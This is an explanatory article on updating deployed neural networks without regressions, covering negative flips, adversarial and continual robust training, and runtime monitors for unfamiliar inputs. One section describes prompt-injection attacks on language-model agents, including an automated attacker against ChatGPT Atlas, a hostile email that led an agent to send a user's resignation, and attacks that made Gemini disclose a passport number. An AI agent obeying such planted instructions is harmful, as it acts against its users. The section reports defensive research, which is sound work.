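# Updating Deployed Neural Networks Without Losing Correct Behaviour

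## What it means to update a deployed neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are set by training on example data. Deployed networks label images, steer vehicles, screen medical requests and classify text. Their owners eventually want to change them. An update is any replacement of the deployed model, whether the new version differs in three weights or in its whole design. The new version can get inputs wrong that the old one got right, even when it makes fewer mistakes in total.

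### The network and the system around it

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write a trained network with n layers as

f(x) = gₙ(gₙ₋₁(… g₂(g₁(x)) …)),

where x is the input, for instance the pixels of an image as a list of numbers, and each g is one layer. A layer takes a list of numbers z, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function σ, so that its output is σ(Wz + b). A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of a layer's output is a unit, or neuron. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed once training ends.

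In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each class. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. If the scores are 2.0 for "car", 1.9 for "truck" and −1.0 for "bicycle", softmax gives about 51%, 46% and 3%, and the label is "car". Raising the truck score by 0.2 would change the label but little else in the output. The inputs at which the two leading scores tie form the decision boundary. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that when an input's margin is small, a slight shift of this boundary is enough to make a correct prediction wrong.

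Networks vary enormously in size. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) describe a small one that decides whether a request for a head-and-neck radiotherapy plan can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. It takes eight numbers (dose limits, volumes, a flag for a missing structure), has two hidden layers of 16 units each, and produces one score, where a positive score means "escalate". The network has 433 parameters. The base version of BERT, the language model that Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) started from in their update experiments in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, has 110 million.

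A deployed neural network is usually a learning-enabled component, which *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) defines as a functional part of a larger system that learns from data. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes the usual arrangement in autonomous vehicles. Perception builds a model of the surroundings, localization works out where the vehicle is, planning picks a course, and control carries it out, with each function's output serving as input to the next. Changing the perception network's output therefore changes what the planner receives. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. The same seems true of updates, since a component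 that scores better on its own may still disrupt a downstream component that depended on its old behaviour.

According to the programme description of DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, a US defence research effort, current assurance methods assume that a system stops learning and evolving once it is deployed.

### Four kinds of update

Owners have several reasons to break that assumption. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) lists shifts in the inputs, newly discovered vulnerabilities and changing regulation. The vulnerabilities include adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. Some inputs also fall into coverage gaps, meaning that training and testing never represented them.

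The mildest common update is fine-tuning, in which the engineer continues training from the old weights on chosen examples, usually in small steps. If θ is the list of old parameters, the new list is θ + u, where u is the accumulated change. Each entry of u may be tiny, but few are zero. When Nusrat and Nusrat fine-tuned their flawed screening networks, nearly every parameter changed.

Retraining on more data is a larger change. The engineer adds newly collected examples to the old training set and trains again on the combined data. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), plain retraining of this kind produces a high rate of negative flips, which are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. It also matters whether retraining begins from random weights or from a general-purpose pre-trained model that the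 old version also started from.

An update can also change the architecture, meaning the number, size or type of layers. Xie and colleagues, for example, studied updates from BERT to a larger BERT and to models with a different design, such as ALBERT. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that a new architecture trained on the same data may well have a lower error rate and still misclassify samples that the old model classified correctly.

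An engineer can also update a network by editing chosen weights and leaving the rest unchanged. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) proposed a tool that uses a network's training history to select the parameters to change. Nusrat and Nusrat gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, a written protocol and each network's raw weights, but no data and no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of 3 parameters. The networks were very small and their faults were planted, so the result provides little evidence about editing large networks.

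### When old and new weights can be compared

How far the weights moved is a sensible measure of an update only if the weight at a given position does the same job in both networks. This is usually true after an edit or a fine-tuning run, because both start from the original network's weights.

Independent training runs offer no such correspondence. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) explains that reordering the units in a hidden layer, and the next layer's incoming weights to match, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 16 units has about 2 × 10¹³ orderings, so the little radiotherapy network, with two such layers, has more than 10²⁶ equivalent weight lists. Chance determines which one a training run reaches, so two networks can have weights that look entirely different and still agree on every input. The paper also presents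 procedures for matching the units of two independently trained networks of the same architecture. Their weights can then sometimes be averaged without loss of performance, but the matching is an extra step and does not always succeed.

How much retraining changes a network's weights depends heavily on the starting point. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in training, changed as little as a single weight in one copy, and trained both copies on identical data in identical order. The copies reliably reached different solutions, but the same change made later in training had no such effect. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable under fine-tuning, though this varied with the task, and for some language models more pre-training reduced stability. So retraining from a shared pre-trained model may leave the weights comparable,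 whereas retraining from scratch normally does not.

With a new architecture, the two lists may differ in length, so only the outputs can be compared. Comparing outputs is useful in the other cases too. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) examined two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random initial weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, yet their results differed on 10.4% of them.

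### Why a correction spreads

A programmer who repairs the code branch that handles expired credit cards can usually read off which inputs reach it. A neural network has no such readable branches, and the same weights help compute the outputs for many inputs, so changing them to correct one input alters the scores of others. Xie and colleagues note that engineers cannot apply unit tests, which check one piece of a program at a time, because a network does not decompose into separate functions.

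A model with two weights shows how correcting one answer can break another. The model computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The input (1, 1) scores −0.5, but the right answer is "yes". Adding 0.3 to both weights, a step in the direction that training would take, raises that score to 0.1 and corrects the answer. The same change raises the score of (1, 0.6) from −0.1 to 0.38, which turns a correct "no" into an incorrect "yes". The score of (1, −1) stays at 1.5.

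What separates the input that broke from the one that did not is its overlap with the corrected input. In this model the overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries: 1.6 for (1, 0.6) and 0 for (1, −1). Multiplying by the step of 0.3 gives the shifts of 0.48 and 0. For a real network the gradient takes the place of the raw input. It records how much each score would move for a small change in each weight. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) defines the quantity

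K(xₒ, xᵤ) = ∇z(xₒ) ∇z(xᵤ)ᵀ,

where z stands for the scores, xᵤ is the input that training corrects and xₒ is any other input. By the chain rule, one small training step of size η changes the scores of xₒ by roughly −η · K(xₒ, xᵤ) · ∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the training error with respect to the scores of xᵤ. K works as a measure of similarity, but of similarity for this particular model with its present weights, and a person looking at two images has no direct way of seeing it. The spread is also useful, since without it a correction would have to be made separately for every input that shares the fault.

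Editing only a few weights limits unintended changes to a network's outputs but does not necessarily prevent them. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports an experiment on a clinical prediction network with 209 parameters that scored one subgroup of patients too low. The repair was supposed to raise the log-odds for that subgroup (the logarithm of the odds that the network assigns to the outcome) by 1.6 and leave other patients' scores unchanged. A short script that rewrote 29 parameters raised the subgroup's log-odds by 1.51, but it also shifted those of other patients by 0.13 on average, which changes the odds by about 14%. Fine-tuning altered 207 parameters and raised the subgroup's log-odds by only 1.20. A shift of 0.13 is harmless for a patient far from any decision threshold but can reverse the decision for a patient close to one.

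### Regression, drift and forgetting

In software engineering, a regression occurs when something that worked before an update stops working after it. Yan and colleagues applied the term to image classifiers, and Xie and colleagues extended it to language models, warning that it is unrelated to statistical regression. Here, regression means the loss of previously correct behaviour after an update.

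People can still mean two different things by "no regression". In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) found both meanings in use among customers of Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company where most of the team works. Some customers ask only that overall accuracy not fall, while others ask that no individual case that used to pass should now fail. The stricter meaning matters to a customer who relies on particular cases, and average accuracy can't show whether it has been met.

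Data drift also makes a deployed system worse, but the cause is a change in the world rather than in the model. Nakagawa and colleagues give the example of a kind of image that is rare at first and becomes frequent after some months in operation. An engineer can tell drift from regression by running both versions of the model on the same stored inputs. If the old version got an input right and the new version gets it wrong, the update caused the error, since nothing else has changed. Drift is often the reason for an update, so a fall in accuracy can easily be due to both.

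Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while a network learns new ones, is closer to regression. It has been widely studied in continual learning, where researchers train one model on a sequence of tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model that learns pairs of classes in sequence and, under ordinary training, loses the earlier pairs as it learns the later ones. This loss counts as regression if the model was in service. Regression can also occur without a new task. Xie and colleagues observed it when they repeated the same fine-tuning, changing only the random seed. It can also occur when the new model shares no weights with the old one and so has nothing to forget.

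### Three demands on an update

The owner of a deployed neural network wants an update to correct the fault that prompted it and keep the answers that were already right. The owner also wants evidence that the update does both, at a cost the organisation can afford.

The first two demands conflict. At the extreme, as Yan and colleagues remark, a copy of the old model has no regressions but corrects nothing. Nakagawa and colleagues found a less trivial conflict when repairing a classifier of car images. Their method searched for new values for a few dozen to a few hundred weights, and one setting controlled how heavily the search counted broken answers against repaired ones. Raising this setting reduced both regressions and repairs. When they required no regressions in either the training or the test images, the number of successful repairs fell to one or none, and in some runs the weights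 hardly changed.

Other repair methods face the same conflict. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 of them under uniform conditions. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model corrected faults best. No single method achieved the best correction and improved accuracy while preserving robustness to small disturbances, fairness between groups and the old model's correct answers. All of them did worse as models grew more complex. The researchers made the comparison partly because an earlier interview study had found that industry was not adopting such methods. Practitioners doubted the published results and feared damage to properties that the repair did not target.

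The demand for proof that is practical to obtain is harder to define, because it depends on what the organisation accepts as proof. Testing on stored examples takes comparatively little effort but covers only those examples, and Nakagawa and colleagues consider a guarantee about unseen data inherently difficult. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, but Cheng and Yan point out that it holds only for one network and one set, so even light fine-tuning or the discovery of inputs outside the set can invalidate it. Repeating the whole evaluation after every change would avoid both problems where feasible, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues think it often is not, because of the computation, the delay, or the lack of access to the original training data. Delaying an update also keeps the old model in service with its known fault.

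## Adversarial examples as a reason to update

Attackers search for adversarial examples, whereas most other faults in a deployed network show up when an awkward input happens to arrive. A model that is accurate on ordinary images can fail on most of the images an attacker has altered. Engineers can train a network to withstand such alterations, but this training also moves the decision boundary for ordinary inputs, and they have to repeat it as attackers find new methods.

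### The attack and the training against it

An attacker starts from an input x with the correct label y and looks for the nearby input that the model handles worst. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* writes this search as

max L(y, f(x′)) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, the number that training minimises, and it grows as the model's output shifts towards a wrong label. ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the alteration, and ε is the attacker's budget, the largest size allowed. The perturbation set contains every altered input within that budget. The ℓ∞ measure caps the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change all of them slightly, whereas the ℓ2 measure caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so the attacker can change a few pixels more strongly. Robust error is the share of test inputs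 that the model misclassifies when an attacker can alter them within the budget.

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the ordinary training problem:

min over f of Σᵢ max L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)),

where the inner maximum again runs over the perturbation set of each training input xᵢ. The engineer wants the weights whose worst-case loss is smallest.

Each training step begins with an attack on the current weights. Holding those weights fixed, the training program computes which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, applies it, and moves the result back into the perturbation set if it falls outside. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) makes ten such changes to each input. The program then computes the loss on the altered input, using the original label, and adjusts the weights slightly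 to reduce it. The next step needs a new attack because the worst input for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones. These repeated attacks are why adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

For example, a model with two inputs, a and b, might compute the score 2a − b and answer class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.05. The point (0.3, 0.5) belongs to class 1, and the model classifies it correctly with a score of 0.1. Lowering a by 0.05 reduces the score by 0.10, and raising b by 0.05 reduces it by another 0.05. Together, these changes bring the score to −0.05 and change the model's answer to class 0.

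Suppose that adversarial training changes the score to a − 0.2b. The same point now scores 0.2 and the attacker can subtract only 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the answer does not change. Shrinking the weights would not have achieved this by itself, since halving both old weights halves the score as well as the amount the attacker can subtract. The repair works because it increases the score relative to the combined size of the weights. The attacker used to need a shift of about 0.033 in each input to reach the decision boundary and now needs about 0.167.

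The point (0.1, 0.3) belongs to class 0. The old model correctly gave it −0.1, but the new model gives it 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.04 and answers class 1, so the repair has introduced an error that occurs even without an attack. An attacker could fool the old model on both points (the second could be pushed up to 0.05). Counting errors with or without an attack, robust error on the two points falls from 100% to 50%, while ordinary error rises from zero to 50%. An owner who looked only at robust error would call the update a success.

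The conflict in this example arises because the model's score is a weighted sum of a and b with no constant term. No such score can classify both points correctly under every permitted alteration, but a score with a constant can, such as a − 0.2. Dai and colleagues suggest that real networks may similarly need more capacity as the range of attacks grows.

### Attacks that arrive one after another

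Adversarial training protects a model against the alterations it was trained on, but may not protect it against others. Dai and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to withstand ℓ2 alterations. It classified 69.7% of the test images correctly under ℓ2 attack, but only 2.08% under StAdv, an attack that distorts images spatially.

A company that had deployed this classifier before learning of StAdv would have to update it, and would want to do so quickly. Dai and colleagues study this situation under the name continual adaptive robustness, a goal some of them proposed in a 2024 position paper. The defender learns of attacks one at a time. For each input, the model's loss is its loss under the worst attack known so far. The defender must keep the average of these losses below a strict limit, except during a grace period after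 each discovery, when a looser limit applies. A successful defence therefore needs some resistance to attacks nobody has described yet, a fast update when one appears, and continued resistance to the earlier ones.

Their method starts with adversarial training on the attack known at deployment and fine-tunes the model whenever a new one appears. In both stages they add a penalty, or regulariser, to the loss:

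λ · (1/m) Σᵢ max ‖h(xᵢ′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂.

Here h(x) is the list of class scores before softmax, m is the number of training inputs, the maximum is over the perturbation set of xᵢ, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is large if an attacker can push the scores far from their values on the unaltered input, whether or not the label changes.

The justification is a bound on how differently one model can perform under two attacks. Let L₁ and L₂ be its average losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger. For each input xᵢ, let d₁(xᵢ) and d₂(xᵢ) be the furthest that each attack can move the scores. With high probability over a random sample of n inputs,

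L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (1/n) Σᵢ [d₁(xᵢ) + d₂(xᵢ)] + D.

M limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change, and D is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as n grows. For a given input, the two attacks produce two lists of scores, and the losses differ by at most M times the distance between those lists. That distance is at most the sum of each list's distance from the unaltered scores. Averaging over the sample and allowing for sampling error gives the bound. Both distances appear on the right-hand side, so making the model less sensitive to a known attack also tightens the bound for an unknown one.

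The bound gives the idea only limited support. Two losses can both be large even if the gap between them is small. The proof also requires a loss that has an upper limit and changes smoothly enough for M to exist. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, and they point instead to the count of errors. That count has a limit, but it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it is not smooth enough. More important for updates, the bound compares two attacks on one model. As the researchers note, it does not compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot guarantee that old protection survives.

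The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from the experiments. The main one used CIFAR-10 and introduced four attacks in order: ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, and ReColor, which shifts an image's colours. With the regulariser, the initial model still scored about 70% under ℓ2 attack. The regulariser also raised its accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23%, although the model had never trained on that attack, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 91.17% to 89.43%.

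Fine-tuning on StAdv alone then reduced accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 69.7% to 45.45% without the regulariser, and from 69.84% to 62.22% with it. The regularised model also did better against StAdv. These are net changes, so the number of robustness negative flips, images on which an attacker can fool the model only after the update, may be larger than the drop in accuracy suggests.

The regulariser slowed the forgetting but did not stop it. After two more rounds of fine-tuning on only the newest attack, accuracy under StAdv had fallen to 25.77% with the regulariser and 3.93% without. Replaying the earlier attacks helped much more. In the version that Dai and colleagues favour, each batch of training images uses one known attack, and the program more often picks attacks that the model currently handles badly. Replay alone gave a final accuracy of 29.44%, counting an image as correct only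 if the model classified it correctly under all four attacks. Adding the regulariser raised this to 34.92%.

The table compares that last model with three ways of training from scratch on all four attacks at once.

| Training method (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy, unaltered images | Average accuracy over four attacks | Accuracy, worst attack per image | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
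| From scratch, average over all attacks | 87.77% | 54.5% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| Successive fine-tuning with replay and regulariser | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

Successive fine-tuning had the best average, though the slowest method did better against the worst attack. Training from scratch with random attacks took half as long, but comparing total hours is a little misleading for an owner who already has a model in service, because initial training accounts for 17.17 of successive fine-tuning's 26.86 hours. Each later update took about three. (Another table in the same paper gives 11.15 hours for the initial training, so the hours are best read as rough.) Dai and colleagues put the total time for retraining from scratch after every discovery at 44 hours, against roughly 17 for successive fine-tuning without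 the regulariser.

Results on the other two datasets were weaker. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, the regulariser raised the final worst-attack accuracy from 36.31% to 42.62%, but the best model trained from scratch reached 55.31%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the regulariser lowered worst-attack accuracy from 10.57% to 8.11%, and training from scratch reached 18.74%. The order of the attacks also mattered. When the CIFAR-10 sequence began with ℓ∞, fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image, without the regulariser, gave the best result.

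So fine-tuning is a fast way to respond to a new attack, and replaying the old attacks seems essential. The regulariser is worth trying, but it may not help. Dai and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning or complete retraining is better in general. Their method also requires somebody to notice the new attack and reproduce it for training, which is easy if researchers publish the attack and much harder if an attacker keeps it private.

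### Repeated hardening of a language-model agent

A language-model agent reads content and acts on it, for instance by opening web pages or sending email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that content so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. The attacker is still searching for an input that makes the model fail, but no small ε limits the search, since anyone can write whatever they like on a web page.

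OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company retrains an agent already in service. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained a separate language model to attack this agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises the injection, often several times. When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it, prioritising the attacks that currently succeed.

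This is the adversarial training step on a much larger scale, and each round ends with a public release. By December 2025, OpenAI had sent a newly trained version of the agent to all Atlas users. It had also strengthened the safeguards around the model, and it says it can use the attacks it finds to identify changes to monitoring and to the model's safety instructions.

There is little public evidence about the effect of that update. OpenAI demonstrated an attack in which a hostile email led the agent to send the user's resignation when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected the attempt and alerted the user, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably decreased. OpenAI's account gives neither success rates nor a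 count of ordinary tasks that the agent used to complete and now fails. The company says it expects prompt injection never to be fully solved. In response, Nolan (2025) reported doubts in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that had been attacking successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. General ability improved dramatically over that time, but resistance to injection did not, and models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. The team therefore added adversarial fine-tuning to the development of Gemini 2.5.

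They first generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and inserted injections that had succeeded in automated attacks. To get good training answers, they ran the model with an added warning and kept the responses that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They used the model's own answers, which were close to its normal output, partly to reduce the risk of damaging its other abilities. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

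One test used 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, with tools that did not appear in the adversarial training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But an attacker facing a new model would develop new injections for it, so the team also reran its attack methods directly against Gemini 2.5, trying to make the model disclose a passport number. In an email task, the strongest method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. In a calendar task, whose tool the team had kept out of the training data, it fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The success rate of another method, which produced strings of mostly random text, fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar task.

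Averaged over three attack methods and two tasks, the success rate fell by about 47 percentage points. That drop can't simply be credited to adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think that its greater ability probably made some of the attacks more effective, which would mean that the training did more than the average suggests, but the comparison can't settle this. It does clearly show that the 18% figure was far too optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge. Re-testing an updated model on stored attacks measures whether the old vulnerabilities have been fixed, but attackers can look for others. Developing a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10.

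The team reports no noticeable loss of general ability, citing a public leaderboard score that matched those of other leading models. This is reassuring about average performance but weak evidence against regression, because it does not compare the same model's answers with and without the adversarial training. The score could also stay high even if the model began refusing some harmless requests.

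### New weights or tighter limits

Retraining is not always the best response to an attack. Rami McCarthy of the security firm Wiz, quoted in BusinessGhana, regards reinforcement learning as only part of the defence. An agent that is not logged in to the user's bank cannot transfer money, however persuasive the hostile text is. OpenAI advises Atlas users to work logged out when a task does not require an account. It also lists link checks, confirmation requests and sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, among its protections. These measures do not change the model's weights, so they can't cause the changes that spread to other behaviour and make weight updates risky. However, a filter or a permission limit may still block something that used to work.

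Some of the Gemini results support this approach. In the calendar task, adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, reduced the strongest attack's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, even though the attacker knew about the warning and had adapted to it. Attacks on Gemini 2.5, which had adversarial training but no warning, succeeded 94.6% of the time. For an owner who needs protection within a week, adding a warning seems to give much more protection for the effort than retraining.

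Shi and colleagues reply that the warning forbids something users may legitimately want, such as sending their passport number to a travel agent. They tested only attacks that needed one extra action from the model, and they suspect that the warning and the classifiers they tried would do worse against attacks that needed more. A filter that flagged improbable text missed the best attack more than 90% of the time, even when it was set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless content, a rate they considered high. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists play on people, so a filter cannot rely on recognising a suspicious string. Shi and colleagues see the underlying problem as the model's failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, which filters do not correct.

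These replies are stronger against filters than against limits on permissions. A filter has to recognise the attack, whereas limiting permissions works even if nobody recognises it. Limits also make a system less useful, so they make most sense for actions that the task does not need. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and answer them, so some of its protection has to come from the model. Shi and colleagues therefore treat adversarial training as necessary but insufficient, and recommend combining it with controls outside the model. When they added the warning to Gemini 2.5, the strongest attack still succeeded in 6.2% of the calendar tests, a lower rate than with either measure alone.

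## Inputs the original data did not cover

A deployed network can also fail without being attacked. Engineers train and test it on examples collected before release, but in use it meets kinds of input that those examples left out. These inputs are hard to notice because the network returns an answer for every input, and its answer to an unfamiliar one may look like any other.

### How a gap opens

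A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed to handle. The definition in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to the robotaxi company Waymo, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic and road features that must be present or absent.

Engineers describe the network's intended domain in words but can train only on a finite sample of it. A description such as "city streets in daylight, wet or dry" covers an unlimited number of scenes. Combinations are the most likely to be missing from the sample, since a combination can be rare even when each of its parts is common. A training set might contain thousands of school buses and thousands of double-parked vans, but no school bus with its stop arm out, half hidden behind a double-parked van.

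Suppose one school-bus encounter in 20,000 has a particular combination of features. A dataset of 20,000 independently sampled encounters would have a (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no example of it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars pass through thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 5,000 a week, a deployed fleet would meet the missing combination about once a month.

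Testing may not reveal gaps in the training data. Under the University of York's guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, test data should cover all the defined operating scenarios and not overlap with the training data. Keeping the two sets apart stops a network from passing by memorising its examples. But if engineers collected both sets in the same city over the same months, both probably lack the same kinds of input.

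It is also hard to estimate how much is missing. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports a finding from MLEAP, a project initiated by the European aviation regulator, EASA, that engineers need to know the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena involved to estimate whether data are complete and representative. This requirement is nearly circular, since the data are often the engineers' main evidence of how common those phenomena are.

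Failures outside the domain need a different response. If a car designed for dry roads encounters snow, it should stop or hand over control. If it drives on, the fault lies in whatever should have enforced the limit, and training its vision network on snow would extend the product rather than repair it. Inside the domain, the owner has claimed that the system works, so a coverage gap is a fault that an update should correct. The boundary can still be unclear, partly because the term is used differently across industries. For road vehicles, it covers the whole automated system, whereas EASA applies it to the AI component alone. The component's domain may then be wider than the aircraft system's, which gives the component more varied data near the edges.

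An owner can also shrink the domain while engineers prepare an update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes such a case from November 2026. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway driving across the United States while it worked on a remedy. This protects people immediately but withdraws a service that may have worked well on most trips. Waymo issued another recall at the same time because of a collision that occurred after a car had followed a police officer's directions and something had temporarily blocked the officer from view. A test collection could easily include many officers directing traffic but none who disappears from view partway through.

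### A monitor that records ranges

Safety guidelines for automated driving, such as ISO TR 4804 and UL 4600, recommend checking for abnormal cases that arise in operation, either live or afterwards. Cheng and Yan describe the intended sequence, in which the owner admits that the first version is imperfect, finds the cases it was not designed for, and improves the network. They find these cases with a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input while the system is running.

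A simple monitor of this kind checks one hidden layer. The engineer runs all the known data through the network and stores the smallest and largest value that each unit produces. Together, these ranges form a state abstraction, a set that contains every value the layer took on the known data. After deployment, the monitor flags any input that takes a unit's value outside its stored range.

Suppose the layer has two units and five stored images give the values (0, 1), (1, 1.5), (2, 2), (3, 2.5) and (4, 3). The monitor records the range [0, 4] for the first unit and [1, 3] for the second. It flags a new image that gives (4.5, 2), because 4.5 is above the first range. An image that gives (0.1, 2.9) passes, because each number is inside its range.

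But no stored image lies near (0.1, 2.9), because in the stored data the second unit was close to 1 whenever the first was close to 0. The monitor passed this image and flagged one that is closer to the stored data. The passed image is about 1.66 from its nearest stored point, (1, 1.5), while the flagged image is 1.12 from (4, 3).

The problem gets much worse in larger layers. If each of 100 units can be near the bottom or the top of its range, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and the monitor accepts all of them, however few occurred in the data. When the monitor raises no flag, every unit stayed within its recorded range, but the owner can't conclude that the network has seen this kind of input before. A flag doesn't necessarily indicate an error either, because the network may have handled the unusual input correctly.

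A monitor can catch more unfamiliar inputs if it also records relations between units. In the example, the second value minus the first ranges from −1 to 1 across the stored images. For (0.1, 2.9) the difference is 2.8, so a monitor that also stored this range would flag it. Such a monitor also raises more false alarms, because a tighter description of the known data excludes more harmless inputs. If it wrongly flags 1% of 5,000 encounters a week, someone has to review 50 recordings.

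No choice of ranges helps if the network discards the important detail before the monitored layer. For example, if the early layers do not respond to a bus's stop arm, two pictures that differ only in whether the arm is out produce identical values in the monitored layer, so the monitor can't tell them apart.

### Scores and coverage measures

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data each input appears and flags inputs whose scores exceed a threshold. One such score is the distance to the nearest stored example in a hidden layer. With a threshold of 1.5, this detector passes (4.5, 2) and flags (0.1, 2.9), whereas the range monitor flagged the first and passed the second. The distance score accounts for combinations of values, but it depends heavily on how the engineer measures distance and sets the threshold.

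A score that takes less computation is the highest softmax probability, with an input treated as unfamiliar if that probability is low. This works when the network spreads probability across several classes for an unfamiliar image, but it can also assign nearly all of it to one class. If an image of a horse-drawn carriage produces scores of 8 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bicycle", softmax gives "car" a probability of 99.9%. This can happen because softmax divides the whole 100% among the classes the network was trained to recognise, with no class for other objects.

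Engineers can test a detector of unfamiliar inputs only on the examples they have obtained. A detector tuned to separate city streets from snow scenes may fail to flag a partly hidden bus, because the scene looks almost like ordinary traffic. Gaps in coverage within the domain are therefore harder to detect than inputs from well outside it, even though the gaps are what an update should fix.

Before release, engineers can use test-coverage measures to check whether their tests have exercised enough of the network. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose activation exceeds a chosen level on at least one test input. It imitates code coverage in ordinary software testing, which counts the lines of a program that the tests have run. The analogy is weak because a line of code often handles an identifiable case, while a unit contributes to many answers.

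The two-unit example shows that tests can get a full score while missing some combinations of unit values. With the level at 0.5, the single image (1, 1.5) activates both units, so one test achieves 100% neuron coverage. A stricter measure divides each unit's range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. With five equal sections per unit, the five stored images reach all ten sections and also score 100%, although none of them is near (0.1, 2.9).

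More generally, such a score may not predict faults because coverage is measured without checking whether the network's answers are correct. A test set can reach every section, or only half of them, regardless of how many images the network gets right. An engineer can also raise coverage with distorted images that no camera would produce. To justify a coverage measure, researchers would have to show that test sets with higher coverage expose more real faults than other test sets of the same size.

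Counting scenarios, as the York guidance does, lets a person see what is missing, but the count is only as good as the list of scenarios. Aviation has no settled answer either. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* reports MLEAP's judgement that the publicly available tools and methods are hard to put into practice. It also cites criticism that some of EASA's proposed objectives can only be verified empirically and others cannot be verified at all.

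### From a flagged input to a new version

When an input is flagged as unfamiliar, the engineer first checks whether a dirty lens or a failed sensor explains the odd values, whether the system was inside its domain, and whether its answer was wrong. One correct answer on an unfamiliar kind of input is only weak evidence that the system will handle similar inputs correctly.

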